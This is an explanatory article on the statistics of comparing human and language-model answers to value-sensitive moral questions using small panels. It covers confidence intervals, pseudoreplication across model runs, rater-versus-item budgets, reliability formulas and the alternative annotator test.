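# Comparing human and language-model answers to value-sensitive questions with small panels

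## What is compared when people and models answer the same open question

Researchers who study large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often ask people and models the same question and compare the answers. Some psychologists want to know whether a model could stand in for human participants. Others want to know whether a model answers moral questions similarly to people. Each person or model that answers is a respondent, each question or scenario is an item, and all the respondents in one comparison make up a panel. Many panels are small, with roughly three to thirty people.

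A question is value-sensitive when its answer depends on what the respondent thinks matters, so two informed people can disagree without either making a factual mistake. Researchers therefore can't score human and model answers against a correct answer, as they could if the question had one. A question is underspecified when it leaves out details the answer depends on, so each respondent must assume something. Many questions are both, but a question can be just one of the two.

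In *puzzles results*, the blogger dynomight asked readers a value-sensitive and fairly complete question. Egg producers kill about seven billion newly hatched male chicks a year. A new technique can determine a chick's sex before it hatches, but it costs an extra two cents per egg. Is it right to require the technique? Readers could ask for more facts, but people who know these and still disagree mostly disagree about how much the chicks matter. About 11 percent of dynomight's readers did not support the requirement.

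Researchers do not always use separate terms for the two properties. FAR.AI's *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* describes a survey from May 2023 with about 1,400 dilemmas, half of them labelled ambiguous, including "Should I tell a white lie?" The label meant that neither of two actions was clearly better, which is close to value-sensitive. But the question also omits what the lie is about, and a reader could easily think the label refers to that.

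### Kasparov and a panel of one

An early test of GPT-3, an OpenAI model, provides a good example of a question that is underspecified but not value-sensitive. Stuart Armstrong, formerly a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described the test in *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences* (2023). He had earlier shown that nobody can deduce the goals of a possibly irrational agent from its behaviour alone. For example, a bad chess move could come from a player who wants to win but blunders, or from one who wants to lose. To choose between these explanations, an observer needs an assumption about what the player is likely to want, which Armstrong calls a normative assumption.

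The computer scientist Stuart Russell questioned whether this mattered in practice. He argued that when Garry Kasparov won a game against the Deep Blue computer in 1997, it would have been ridiculous to suppose that he was trying to lose and failed. Armstrong agreed about that game, but thought the context made Kasparov's aim obvious, and tested GPT-3 with two different contexts. In one prompt (the whole text given to a model, including any instructions), Kasparov plays Deep Blue for $700,000. In the other, he plays his young daughter, whom he is trying to encourage. In both, he moves a queen to d3 when d4 would have been better, and Armstrong asked GPT-3 for its best guess about whether Kasparov really wants to win.

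GPT-3 answered that Kasparov "definitely" wanted to beat the computer. It answered that his intentions in the game against the daughter were hard to know, but that he probably cared more about her enjoying it than about winning.

Both versions are about another person's motive, so Kasparov could settle the question by answering honestly. The daughter version leaves out how well she plays and whether he chose the worse move on purpose. Respondents have to fill such gaps from experience. Armstrong, for example, had tried to lose to a young daughter without making it too obvious.

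Armstrong, who wrote the prompts, was also the only person on the human side of the comparison, and called both replies sensible. A panel of one can catch an absurd reply and may be enough for a question this easy, but it can't show how far a second person would have agreed. The model side was shaky too, because "GPT-3" referred to more than one model. A commenter got the same results from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, but a huge range of unhelpful answers from the original davinci model.

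Armstrong used the same method on a harder case in *Value generalisation 2* (2026). The prompt describes someone gripping a "fellow" by the neck and arguing that this fellow, being small, pale and a bit stupid, is not a real human. The fellow could be a plucked chicken, as in the old story about Diogenes mocking Plato's definition of man. Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable noticed the resemblance to the story but still took the fellow for a human. Armstrong takes this as a sign that models lack the human skill of noticing when a description does not fit the situation. That may be true, but Armstrong does not report putting the prompt to any other person and concedes that the wording was misleading. If nine in ten people also took the fellow for a human, the example would be weak evidence of a skill that models lack. Values are harder to assess because, as Armstrong writes in the same essay, there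 is no ground truth to test them against. Other people's answers are often the only standard available.

### What the researcher wants to find out

A researcher may want to find which answers occur at all. Jansen (2010), in *The Logic of Qualitative Survey Research*, calls this kind of study a qualitative survey, which examines how diverse characteristics are in a population, as distinct from a statistical survey, which examines how frequent each one is. A few well-chosen people can reveal much of that diversity. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) had 35 people sort value statements into columns with fixed quotas, and looked for a small number of sorting patterns that several people shared. The patterns stayed much the same when the researchers dropped any one person and repeated the analysis, which is good evidence that no single respondent created a pattern. The study did not try to estimate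 how common each pattern is among people in general.

Estimating how common each answer is takes more people, and the estimate also depends on how they were recruited. *AI and My Values* (2026) describes its 20 participants as diverse rather than representative. The group included 15 cultural identities, but the participants were in their twenties and were recruited through personal and professional networks. Another 200 people from the same networks would probably also be young and well connected to researchers.

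A researcher may also want to judge whether a model differs from people. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared eleven models with four people on 20 scenarios. None of the models differed significantly from the human ratings when they chose a point on a rating scale, but nine did when they wrote open-ended answers. The paper describes its human evaluation as limited. The rating-scale result is weak evidence of similarity, because a test with only four people can miss a sizeable difference.

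Even if the difference is real, the model is not necessarily at fault. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that human judgements can have when developers use them to train a model: they can extend the designers' own views, provide evidence about some fact, or carry authority because the judges represent the wider population. The distinction also helps with comparisons. If the panel serves as evidence, the researcher should ask how well placed its members are to know the answer. If it has authority, the researcher has to say whom it represents, and it is hard to argue that ten of the researcher's acquaintances represent any wider population.

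### Own judgement and predicted judgement

Two people can hear the same scenario and answer different questions about it. Someone can consistently give different answers to "Is it right to do this?" and "Would most people think it right?", because the first is about their own judgement and the second is about their prediction of other people's.

The 1,547 readers who took part in dynomight's survey gave their own answers and also predicted what percentage of current Western adults would agree. Eight models made only the prediction. On one puzzle, whether Alice should secretly and painlessly kill a rich, dying grandmother to give the inheritance to charity, 12 percent of the readers personally agreed. A model's percentage should be compared with the readers' average prediction rather than with that 12 percent, because the model was estimating the views of Western adults, not those of the readers.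 The models came fairly close to the readers' average prediction. Since nobody polled Western adults, this shows that the models and readers made similar predictions, but not whether those predictions were accurate.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) shows how much the choice of question matters. Six models read short cases in which someone witnesses a crime, and the cases varied in how well the witness knew the offender. Each case came with one of three questions: is it right to report the crime, do people report it, or do you report it? On average, the models answered yes more than 90 percent of the time when asked whether reporting was right or whether they would do it themselves, but only about half the time when asked whether people do it.

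The human check in that study mixed the two kinds of judgement. Four members of the research team decided whether each of 80 cases *should* be reported, and the paper compared their decisions with the models' predictions of what witnesses *do*. The models and the four people put the cases in nearly the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.94. But the paper acknowledges that it cannot measure how well the predictions match real behaviour without human responses to its scenarios.

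In a comparison, a model's "own judgement" can mean the answer it gives when the question asks what it would do or what is right. That answer matters to users who receive it as advice, so a comparison can go ahead without settling whether models really have judgements of their own. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, argues that they do not. On this view, someone who types "Mao Zedong was..." into a chatbot is asking which words are likely to come next, given the model's training, and the reply expresses no opinion about Mao. Lin also warns against treating a model as the average person.

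### People, models, runs and items

In an invented example, a researcher asks, "A friend asks you to keep a secret that could hurt someone. Do you keep it?" Twelve people take part. The researcher excludes two, and seven of the remaining ten answer yes. The researcher also asks one model the question 20 times, each in a new conversation, and it answers yes every time.

The question asks for the respondent's own judgement. It is value-sensitive because people weigh loyalty and harm differently. It is also underspecified because it does not say who might be hurt or how badly, so respondents may give different answers only because they imagine different secrets.

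The figures 70 percent of ten and 100 percent of 20 count different things. The ten are people, and the 20 are runs, each a single answer drawn from a model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes the unit of observation, here a single reply, from the unit of analysis, which is what the researcher draws a conclusion about. If a researcher averages 20 runs into one figure for a model, the unit of analysis is that single model. Treating the runs as 20 participants is an error known as pseudoreplication because, as *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains, all the runs come from the same network with the same training history. The runs may be independent draws from what that model tends to produce, but they are not independent in the way that ten different people are.

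The 20 runs are informative about this model, with this wording and these settings. Most models have a setting called temperature, which controls how random their word choices are. At temperature zero, a model gives nearly the same reply each time, so 20 identical answers may add almost no information to the first. At a higher temperature, 20 identical answers show a firm tendency, which would not be surprising in a recent model. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that newer models such as GPT-5.1 lean strongly one way or the other on each scenario, while the older Llama-2-7B-Chat was more often in between.

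Studies do not always make the number of runs clear. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* describes three runs per prompt with different random seeds in its main text, but a single pass with no repeated sampling in its appendix.

Counting answers instead of people can also make a panel look larger than it is. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), 198 students each made a choice in four scenarios, for a total of 792 decisions. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) collected 250 choices from 25 people, who each judged ten pairs of characters. The researchers calculated the margin of error by repeatedly resampling participants at random, keeping each person's ten answers together, so it reflects a panel of 25.

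A study can also have many participants but few answers per item. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025), 156 people wrote what someone might say in a given situation. There were 208 situations, and the plan was to get at least three human answers to each. That may be enough to describe how people are polite in general, but it gives a panel of only about three for any one situation.

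A study that generalises from the models it tested to models at large has only one observation per model, however many times each model was run. *GYROval* (2026) warns that even with 11 to 20 models, the usual significance tests produce more false positives than their nominal 5 percent. The secret-keeping example has one model and one item. We can calculate how much its ten people and 20 runs can establish, but extra runs would not support conclusions about models in general or secrets in general.

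### Why panels are small

Cost is a poor reason to stop at ten people when asking the general public a short question, though it is the usual explanation. Model answers are cheaper than human ones. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, responses from six models to 1,296 prompts cost about $200 in total, or less than three cents each. But a funded project can usually afford human answers too. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 American adults received $11.96 an hour for sessions with a median length of 28.8 minutes, or roughly $1,150 in total pay.

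A small panel is easier to justify when the researcher needs clinicians or moral philosophers, who are scarce, busy and hard to recruit in large numbers online. Panels also tend to be smaller when the answers are long, because someone has to read them and decide what each respondent meant, or when the procedure is long. The 20 people in *AI and My Values* talked with a chatbot in a series of sessions before choosing between two charts of their own values. Some small panels, such as the four-person check on the crime-reporting cases, are pilots meant to expose confusing questions before the researcher pays for a full study.

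Habit is probably another reason panels are small. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 language-technology papers in which people assessed long texts written by models. These people were grading answers rather than giving their own, but many of the same researchers run both kinds of study. Among the papers that reported how many people took part, the median was three. None of the 284 used a power analysis, the standard calculation of how many observations a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

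## Statistical theory: how many people, questions and model runs are needed

In the secret-keeping example, seven of ten people answered yes, as did all 20 runs of one model. These numbers are small enough to do a power analysis and several related calculations by hand.

### What seven out of ten can show

The researcher usually cares about the population that the ten people came from. A confidence interval gives the range of population shares that fit the sample reasonably well. Edwin Wilson proposed one in 1927 that works well for small samples. It contains every population share that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share. If p is the observed share, n is the number of people and z is 1.96 (the value for 95 percent confidence), the two ends of the interval are

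[ p + z²/(2n) ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.7 and n = 10, this gives 0.64 ± 0.25, or about 40 to 89 percent. The people who would keep the secret could be a minority of the population or a large majority. If 70 of 100 people had said yes, the interval would run from 60 to 78 percent. Halving the width takes about four times as many people.

Many textbooks give a simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n). It fails when everyone gives the same answer, because p(1 − p) is then zero and the interval has no width. For the model's 20 yes answers in 20 runs, the simple formula gives exactly 100 percent, while Wilson's gives 84 to 100 percent.

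Both formulas assume that each person is drawn at random from the population, but the researcher's acquaintances are not a random sample. The formulas also do not account for the two people the researcher excluded.

### Views that a small panel misses

A small panel is better at showing that a view exists. One person who understands the question and answers no is enough to show that some people would not keep the secret. It is harder to conclude anything from an answer that nobody gives. If 20 percent of the population hold a view, each randomly chosen person has an 80 percent chance of not holding it. The probability that nobody in a panel of n people holds it is therefore 0.8ⁿ. The same calculation works for rarer views:

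| People in the panel | Chance of missing a view that 20% hold | Chance of missing a view that 10% hold | Chance of missing a view that 5% hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 77% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% | 60% |
| 14 | 4% | 23% | 49% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 4% | 21% |

A panel is more likely to miss at least one view when there are several to find. Suppose a question has five possible answers and a fifth of the population would give each one. A panel of ten people will miss at least one answer almost half the time.

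When a model gives an answer that nobody on a small panel gave, other people may still hold that view. If none of ten people give an answer, the 95 percent upper limit on its share of the population is 26 percent. With 30 people the limit is about 10 percent, which is low enough to call the answer uncommon but not to conclude that nobody would give it.

### Ten people and 20 runs

To test whether the model's answers differ from the people's, the researcher could use Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. Three of the 30 answers are "no". If it made no difference who was answering, those three would fall at random among the 30, and the chance that all three would come from the ten people would be (10 × 9 × 8)/(30 × 29 × 28), or about 0.03. This p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the researcher might report that the model differs significantly from people.

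This test wrongly counts 20 runs as 20 respondents. If one of the seven people who said yes were asked the question 20 times, and forgot it after each answer, that person would probably say yes every time. The same test would give the same p-value, implying that this person differs significantly from the panel they belong to. Extra runs make the problem worse. With 200 yes answers from the model, p falls to about 0.00008, even though no more people or models have been asked.

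If the model counts as one respondent, eight of the 11 answers are yes. A respondent picked at random would have said yes 73 percent of the time, so the model's yes is not unusual. Fisher's test gives p = 1, which is no evidence of a difference.

Runs are the right unit when the claim is only about how one model answers one wording with one set of settings. The p-value of 0.03 can therefore be used to judge whether this model says yes at a different rate from the population that the ten people came from. It probably does, but so would most individual people, because anyone with a firm view says yes at a different rate from a divided population.

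Even for the narrow question, ten people are too few to detect most differences. If the model says yes in all 20 runs, at least three of the ten people have to say no for p to fall below 0.05 (two would give p = 0.10). A panel of ten will include at least three people who say no only 62 percent of the time if 70 percent of the population would say yes, and only 32 percent of the time if 80 percent would. Finding no significant difference with ten people is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

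The number of runs needed depends on how much the model's answers vary. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* suggests 5 to 100 runs, or a stopping rule fixed in advance, such as continuing until the 95 percent interval extends no more than 0.2 points either side of the mean score on a five-point scale. That takes about 25 runs if the scores have a standard deviation of half a point, and about 97 if the standard deviation is one point. Each run should be a separate session, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. The researcher should also check that no software between them and the model is returning a stored reply. Repeated runs are still useful with the temperature set to zero, because the provider may update the model without notice and the same prompt may then produce a different answer.

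When a study has several models, the survey statistician Leslie Kish's formula for the design effect shows how little repeated runs add to a claim about models in general. The design effect is 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of runs per model and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between models. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers. If a researcher runs five models 20 times each and ρ is 0.9, the design effect is 18.1, so the 100 runs are worth about 5.5 independent answers.

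*GYROval*, which uses this formula, also recommends averaging the runs within each question before calculating a standard error, so that each question counts once. Averaging does not help much if there are few models. With 11 to 20 models, the paper puts the inflated false-positive rate at 8 to 12 percent, and it gives about 50 models as a standard minimum.

Treating related answers as independent can greatly overstate the sample size in studies that generate a lot of text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and every answer to them as a single unit. For one of its measurements, counting each row of data separately would have inflated the effective sample more than a hundredfold. According to the paper, readers rarely notice this mistake because it narrows the interval without changing the estimate.

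### More people or more questions

A researcher who can afford a fixed number of human answers has to choose between asking more questions and having more people answer each one. For example, 1,000 answers could come from 100 people answering ten questions each or from ten people answering 100 each. In the literature on this choice, N is the number of items (here, questions) and K is the number of people who answer each item, so the budget is N × K answers.

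Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, studied the choice by simulation. They started from datasets of human ratings, such as how toxic or offensive an online comment is. Few such datasets have many ratings per item, and the two main ones had five, so they fitted probability distributions to the ratings and used them to generate as many artificial items and raters as they wanted. They also generated answers for two imaginary models. Model A's answers came from the same distribution as the human ratings, while model B's were slightly distorted. A good study design should therefore detect that A matches the human ratings better.

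Five to ten ratings per item were not enough for many common measures, including mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's rating of an item and the average human rating of it. Even with 1,000 items, a study using this measure needed at least 25 raters per item to reach significance. With a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could give better results than rating more items.

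But the best split between items and raters per item depended on the measure. Homan and colleagues also tested a measure called Wins, which counts the items on which A is closer than B to the human average. If A's error on an item is 0.10 and B's is 0.12, A wins, and it still wins if another set of raters moves its error to 0.11. Extra raters rarely change the winner of an item, so the money is better spent on extra items. Mean absolute error changes with each of these small shifts, so it benefits more from extra raters, who make each item's average steadier.

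These simulations treated every rating as coming from a new person. In real studies the same people answer many items, and someone who is strict about one comment tends to be strict about the next. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much this matters using DICES, a dataset in which 123 raters each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. They resampled the ratings in two ways, either picking new raters for each item or picking one set of raters and keeping it for all the items, as in a real panel.

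Keeping the same raters made differences harder to detect. With 5,000 ratings and a measure of accuracy based on the most common human label, p rose from 0.019 to 0.045. With 1,000 ratings and a version of mean absolute error that compares the full distributions of labels, p rose from 0.020 to 0.032. The best K for this second measure rose from 40 to 100, which reduced the number of items from 25 to ten. The researchers did not test K above 100, so the best value could be higher. When they made model B's distortion smaller, the difference in accuracy was not significant even with 50,000 ratings.

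Pandita and colleagues also summarise their earlier study of five datasets with categorical labels, which also supported using more people per item. They found that a budget of 1,000 ratings or fewer could capture the range of human answers if more than ten people answered each item.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) found the opposite for machine translation in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. Rankings of translation systems were consistently more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings per document on half as many documents. Professional translators marked the errors in translations of 181 documents. Each document had 15 translations into German and 13 into Chinese, nearly all by machines, and three translators checked each translation. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by sampling from these ratings. They measured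 stability by how often a repeat of a study kept the order of every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first.

Most of the conflict comes from what each study was trying to estimate. Suppose a rating depends on the item, on how strict the rater is in general, and on whatever is left over, and call the variances of these three parts V_item, V_person and V_rest. If a new person gives every rating, the variance of the overall average is

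V_item/N + (V_person + V_rest)/(N × K)

The budget fixes N × K, so the second term stays the same however the researcher divides the ratings. The first term shrinks as N grows, so the best K is one. Riley and colleagues ranked systems by their overall averages, and their result is consistent with this formula. Mean absolute error, by contrast, requires an accurate human average for each item, because opposite errors on different items do not cancel. Only a larger K makes each item's average more accurate.

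The task may also matter. Riley and colleagues used trained professionals and warn that their advice may not suit studies with non-experts. They cite a 2015 study by Yvette Graham and colleagues, which concluded that translation scores from crowd workers needed at least 15 ratings per item. Riley and colleagues also had at most three ratings of each translation and compared only one rating with two, so the values of K they tested were nowhere near as large as those in the other simulations. Still, I would not attribute the conflict to translation alone, since Pandita and colleagues found that a K of one was best for accuracy on a second dataset of toxic comments.

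Small panels usually have the same people answer every item, and this adds a limit that more items cannot remove. If P people each answer all N items, the variance of the overall average becomes

V_item/N + V_person/P + V_rest/(N × P)

The middle term depends only on the number of people. Suppose people's general strictness has a standard deviation of half a point on a five-point scale. With ten people, the margin of error is then about 0.3 points, even if each person answers a thousand questions. Extra questions help a researcher generalise from one secret to secrets in general, but not from ten people to everyone else.

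### Reliable averages of people who disagree

Some researchers choose the size of a panel by asking how reliable its average will be. Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula for this in 1910. If ρ₁ is the correlation between two people's ratings of the same items, the average of k people's ratings has reliability

ρₖ = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁)

This is the correlation to expect between the panel's average ratings and those of another panel of k people from the same population.

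Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) used the formula in *PainterBench* to plan a study in which people rated the creativity of drawings by AI models. In a pilot with 30 drawings, ρ₁ was 0.33. With 12 raters, the formula gives a reliability of 3.96/4.63, or about 0.85. A pilot that small could easily have overestimated ρ₁, so they also tried the lower end of its confidence interval, 0.21, which gives 0.76. They chose 12 raters because both values were above their target of 0.75. If ρ₁ had been 0.05, they would have needed 57 raters to reach that target.

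In the full study, agreement between individual raters was only 0.25, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The reliability of the 12-person average was 0.80. The average was more reliable because the raters' differences cancelled out, not because they agreed more with each other.

When the differences between people's answers are mistakes, a researcher wants them to cancel out in the average. If 12 people estimate the length of a line, their average is probably closer to the true length than a typical single estimate. A value-sensitive question may have no true answer for the average to approach. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) makes a similar point about labelling tasks, where variation between people is not necessarily noise to be removed.

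A panel's average answers can be reliable even when its members often disagree. Suppose 70 percent of people say yes to half of the yes-or-no questions in a questionnaire, and 50 percent say yes to the other half. The correlation between two people's answers is then only about 0.04. But the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of 100 people a reliability of 0.81, because a second panel of 100 would put the questions in much the same order of popularity, even though people are split on every question. On the questions where 70 percent say yes, a model that answered "70 percent yes" would match the average closely, but a model that answered "yes" would match more individual people.

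High reliability is a poor reason to replace a panel's answers with their average. If half the panel choose 1 on a five-point scale and the other half choose 5, a larger panel will give a more stable average of 3, even though nobody chose 3. Researchers need to report the response distribution, meaning the share of people who gave each answer. With ten people, those shares are imprecise, and the Wilson interval shows by how much.

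### How many people a model is worth

Researchers sometimes estimate what a population would say by asking a model to answer in the role of many different people. Collecting thousands of these answers costs little, but it can make the result worse. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) explains why.

In an example from Huang and colleagues, 40 percent of people would give a certain answer, but the model gives it 60 percent of the time. With a handful of runs, the interval probably includes 40 percent but is too wide to be useful. As the runs accumulate, it narrows around 60 percent. The ordinary formula gives about 50 to 70 percent after 100 runs and 57 to 63 percent after 1,000. Both intervals exclude the true value of 40 percent, although the second looks much more precise. In the simulation that Huang and colleagues plot, the interval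 is too wide up to about six runs and misses the true value from about 18 runs onwards.

The best number of runs depends on how far the model is from people, which the researcher doesn't know for a new question. Huang and colleagues estimate it from old questions:

1. The researcher collects a set of similar questions that many real people have already answered.
2. The model answers each of these questions many times, each time with the profile of a different simulated person.
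3. For every possible number of runs, the researcher calculates an interval from the model's answers to each question. The method widens these intervals by a chosen factor. In the experiments the factor was 2, which makes an interval roughly as wide as one from half as many runs.
4. The researcher counts how often the human average falls outside the interval.
5. The researcher picks the largest number of runs at which this happens for no more than 2.5 percent of the questions, provided that every smaller number also passes. The new question then gets that number of runs.

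For a 95 percent interval, the limit on observed misses is 2.5 percent rather than 5, because the human averages are themselves estimates. When an interval misses the true population value, the human sample average falls on the far side of that value from the interval about half the time. Only those cases are certain to be counted as misses, so the count may include only half of the intervals that miss the true value.

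The method works for any model, however poor, because a poor model gets fewer runs and a wider interval. But it needs a good supply of old questions. With m of them, the guaranteed coverage can fall below the nominal level by up to √(2/m), so with 100 questions a nominal 95 percent interval is only guaranteed to be right about 81 percent of the time. In the experiments, coverage was much better than this, and was close to or above the target. A researcher with a single new dilemma and ten acquaintances can't use the method because they have no set of old questions.

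The chosen number of runs divided by the widening factor is what Huang and colleagues call the effective human sample size. They compare the model to a call centre staffed by a fixed number of real people chosen at random from the population, where each run is a call answered by one of them. If the call centre has 58 people, a thousand calls will give a very precise estimate of what those 58 think, but no more information about the population than the 58 could provide.

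The figure of 58 is the estimate for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 385 opinion questions that the Pew Research Center had asked American adults. GPT-4o had the highest estimate of the eight models tested, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to imitate pupils' right and wrong answers, the estimate for every model was about 20 people or fewer. The newest model tested was GPT-5 mini, from 2025, so these figures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

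A random sample of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question. GPT-4o estimated average American opinion about as accurately as a sample of that size, so it did better than a random panel of ten would have, and probably better than ten of the researcher's acquaintances. But this figure applies to one way of prompting and one kind of question, and we can't assume it holds when the model gives its own judgement on whether to keep a secret. If a model says yes 99 percent of the time and 70 percent of people do, the ordinary confidence interval for the model's answer excludes the human figure after a single run.

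Li and colleagues measured something closer to a model's own judgement. They had 32 models each give one label to each of 1,000 items in three language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each item already had labels from 100 people. The researchers measured the gap between the models' shares of each label and the human shares, then calculated how many randomly chosen people would have produced the same error. Together, the 32 models estimated the human shares as accurately as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on the three tasks. On a separate set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity, another panel of 32 models was as accurate as 1.5 people.

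Adding more models would barely help, because different models tend to make the same errors. Li and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth at most about four people on any of the three language tasks. The estimate also depends on what the researcher wants to match. When Li and colleagues compared how varied the errors were instead of how large, the same 32 models were worth between 4.2 and 6.5 people.

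These figures also depend on the number of human respondents. When Li and colleagues used five human labels per item as the standard instead of 100, the estimates based on variety fell from 4.2, 6.5 and 6.5 to about 3.4, 4.4 and 4.3. Five people give only a rough estimate of the human shares, and any error in that estimate enters the comparison with every model. A small panel can therefore make models look further from people, and more alike in their mistakes, than they are.

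## Tests that set a model against the members of a small human panel

Ten people are too few to estimate closely what share of a population would say yes, but they are enough to test whether a model agrees with the members of a panel as well as they agree with each other. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed such a test, the alt-test, in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It works with as few as three people. They designed it to check whether a model can replace paid human labellers in tasks such as deciding whether a restaurant review is positive. The same calculation works on answers to value-sensitive questions, but there it can give a model a higher score for ignoring minority views.

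### How the alternative annotator test works

The test compares the model with one person at a time. For a panel member called Ana, it works as follows:

1. The researcher sets Ana's answers aside. For each question, the researcher calculates what share of the other people gave the same answer as the model, and what share gave the same answer as Ana. (For numerical ratings, the test uses the distance from the other people's ratings instead.)
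2. The model's advantage rate is the proportion of questions on which it matched the others at least as well as Ana did. Ana's advantage rate is the proportion on which she matched them at least as well as the model did. A tie counts for both.
3. The researcher tests whether the model's rate is higher than Ana's rate minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the lower cost of using a model. With n questions, the test statistic is t = (d − ε)/(s/√n), where d is Ana's rate minus the model's and s is the standard deviation of the differences on single questions.
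4. The researcher repeats this for every other panel member, then corrects for the number of tests, since each one is another chance of a false positive. The correction, named after Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a threshold. With three people the thresholds are about 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The researcher finds the largest p-value that is within its threshold, and the model beats that person and everyone with a smaller p-value.
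5. The share of people the model beats is ω (omega). The model passes if ω is at least 0.5, so on a panel of three it has to beat two people.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model can therefore "beat" an expert despite doing worse, as long as the researcher can show that it is less than 20 percentage points behind. This is a non-inferiority test, which checks that one option is not worse than another by more than a fixed margin.

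### Three people and five questions

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe answer five yes-or-no questions about whether to keep a friend's secret, and a model says yes to all five.

| Question | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | no | yes |

Ana and the model gave the same answer to every question except the fourth, where the model said yes, as Ben and Chloe did, and Ana matched neither of them. The other four questions are ties, which count for both, so the model's advantage rate is five out of five and Ana's is four out of five. Ben loses on question 3, so his rate is also four out of five. Chloe loses on questions 2 and 5, so hers is three out of five.

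The model never does worse than a person, but the test does not count it as beating anyone. For fewer than 30 questions, Calderon and colleagues recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether they mostly point the same way. With the allowance ε set at 0.1, each tie becomes a small advantage for the model, so all five differences favour it. If each difference were equally likely to point either way, the probability of all five favouring the model would be 1/32, or 0.031. This is the smallest p-value that five answers can give, and it is above even the loosest threshold, 0.027, so the model's ω is zero however well it does.

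With six questions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/64, so a model with a perfect record could pass. But turning one tie into a loss would shift the comparison by 17 percentage points, more than the allowance. Calderon and colleagues ask for at least 30 questions and find that 50 to 100 are usually enough, although an ε of 0.1 often takes 100 to 150. If the pattern in the table held over 30 questions, the model would beat all three people. Some studies use panels of three. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) ran the test with three graduate students, on sets of 74 and 72 items.

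### What a pass depends on

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 2024. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one way of prompting. With ε above 0.3, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset, and with ε below 0.05, nearly every model failed. A researcher comparing values is usually not trying to save money on labelling, so an ε above zero is hard to justify. Calderon and colleagues set ε to zero when testing whether a model outperforms people.

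A researcher can also make a pass more likely by trying many models and prompts, because the correction in step 4 covers only the number of people. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automatic grading, reports that, according to the alt-test, models could grade 90 of 103 criteria. It counted a criterion if at least one combination of model and prompt passed. Only 42 percent of the 5,787 combinations it evaluated passed.

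### When different people answer different questions

The alt-test compares the model with specific people, so each of them must answer a good number of the questions. Many datasets do not meet this condition, because each person answered only a few questions or the researchers did not record who gave which answer. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposed a version that requires only that each question have at least three human answers, which can come from anyone.

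AltRA-Test measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The researcher draws a random sample of the questions, with replacement, and three human answers to each. The researcher then copies this all-human panel and replaces one of the three answers to each question with the model's, which makes a mixed panel. The researcher calculates alpha for both panels and repeats the whole procedure, 300 times in the main experiments. The model passes if the mixed panel's alpha plus a margin exceeds the all-human alpha in at least 95 percent of the repetitions. The margin is a tenth of the difference between 1 and the all-human alpha, so it is 0.06 when that alpha is 0.4.

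Omar and colleagues first checked the test on simulated data, where they knew whether the model was more accurate than the people. Among the more accurate models, 88 percent passed with 100 items and 98 percent passed with 200. Fewer than 5 percent of the less accurate models passed. The test needs more items when questions have only two possible answers. With 200 such items, 82 percent of the more accurate models passed.

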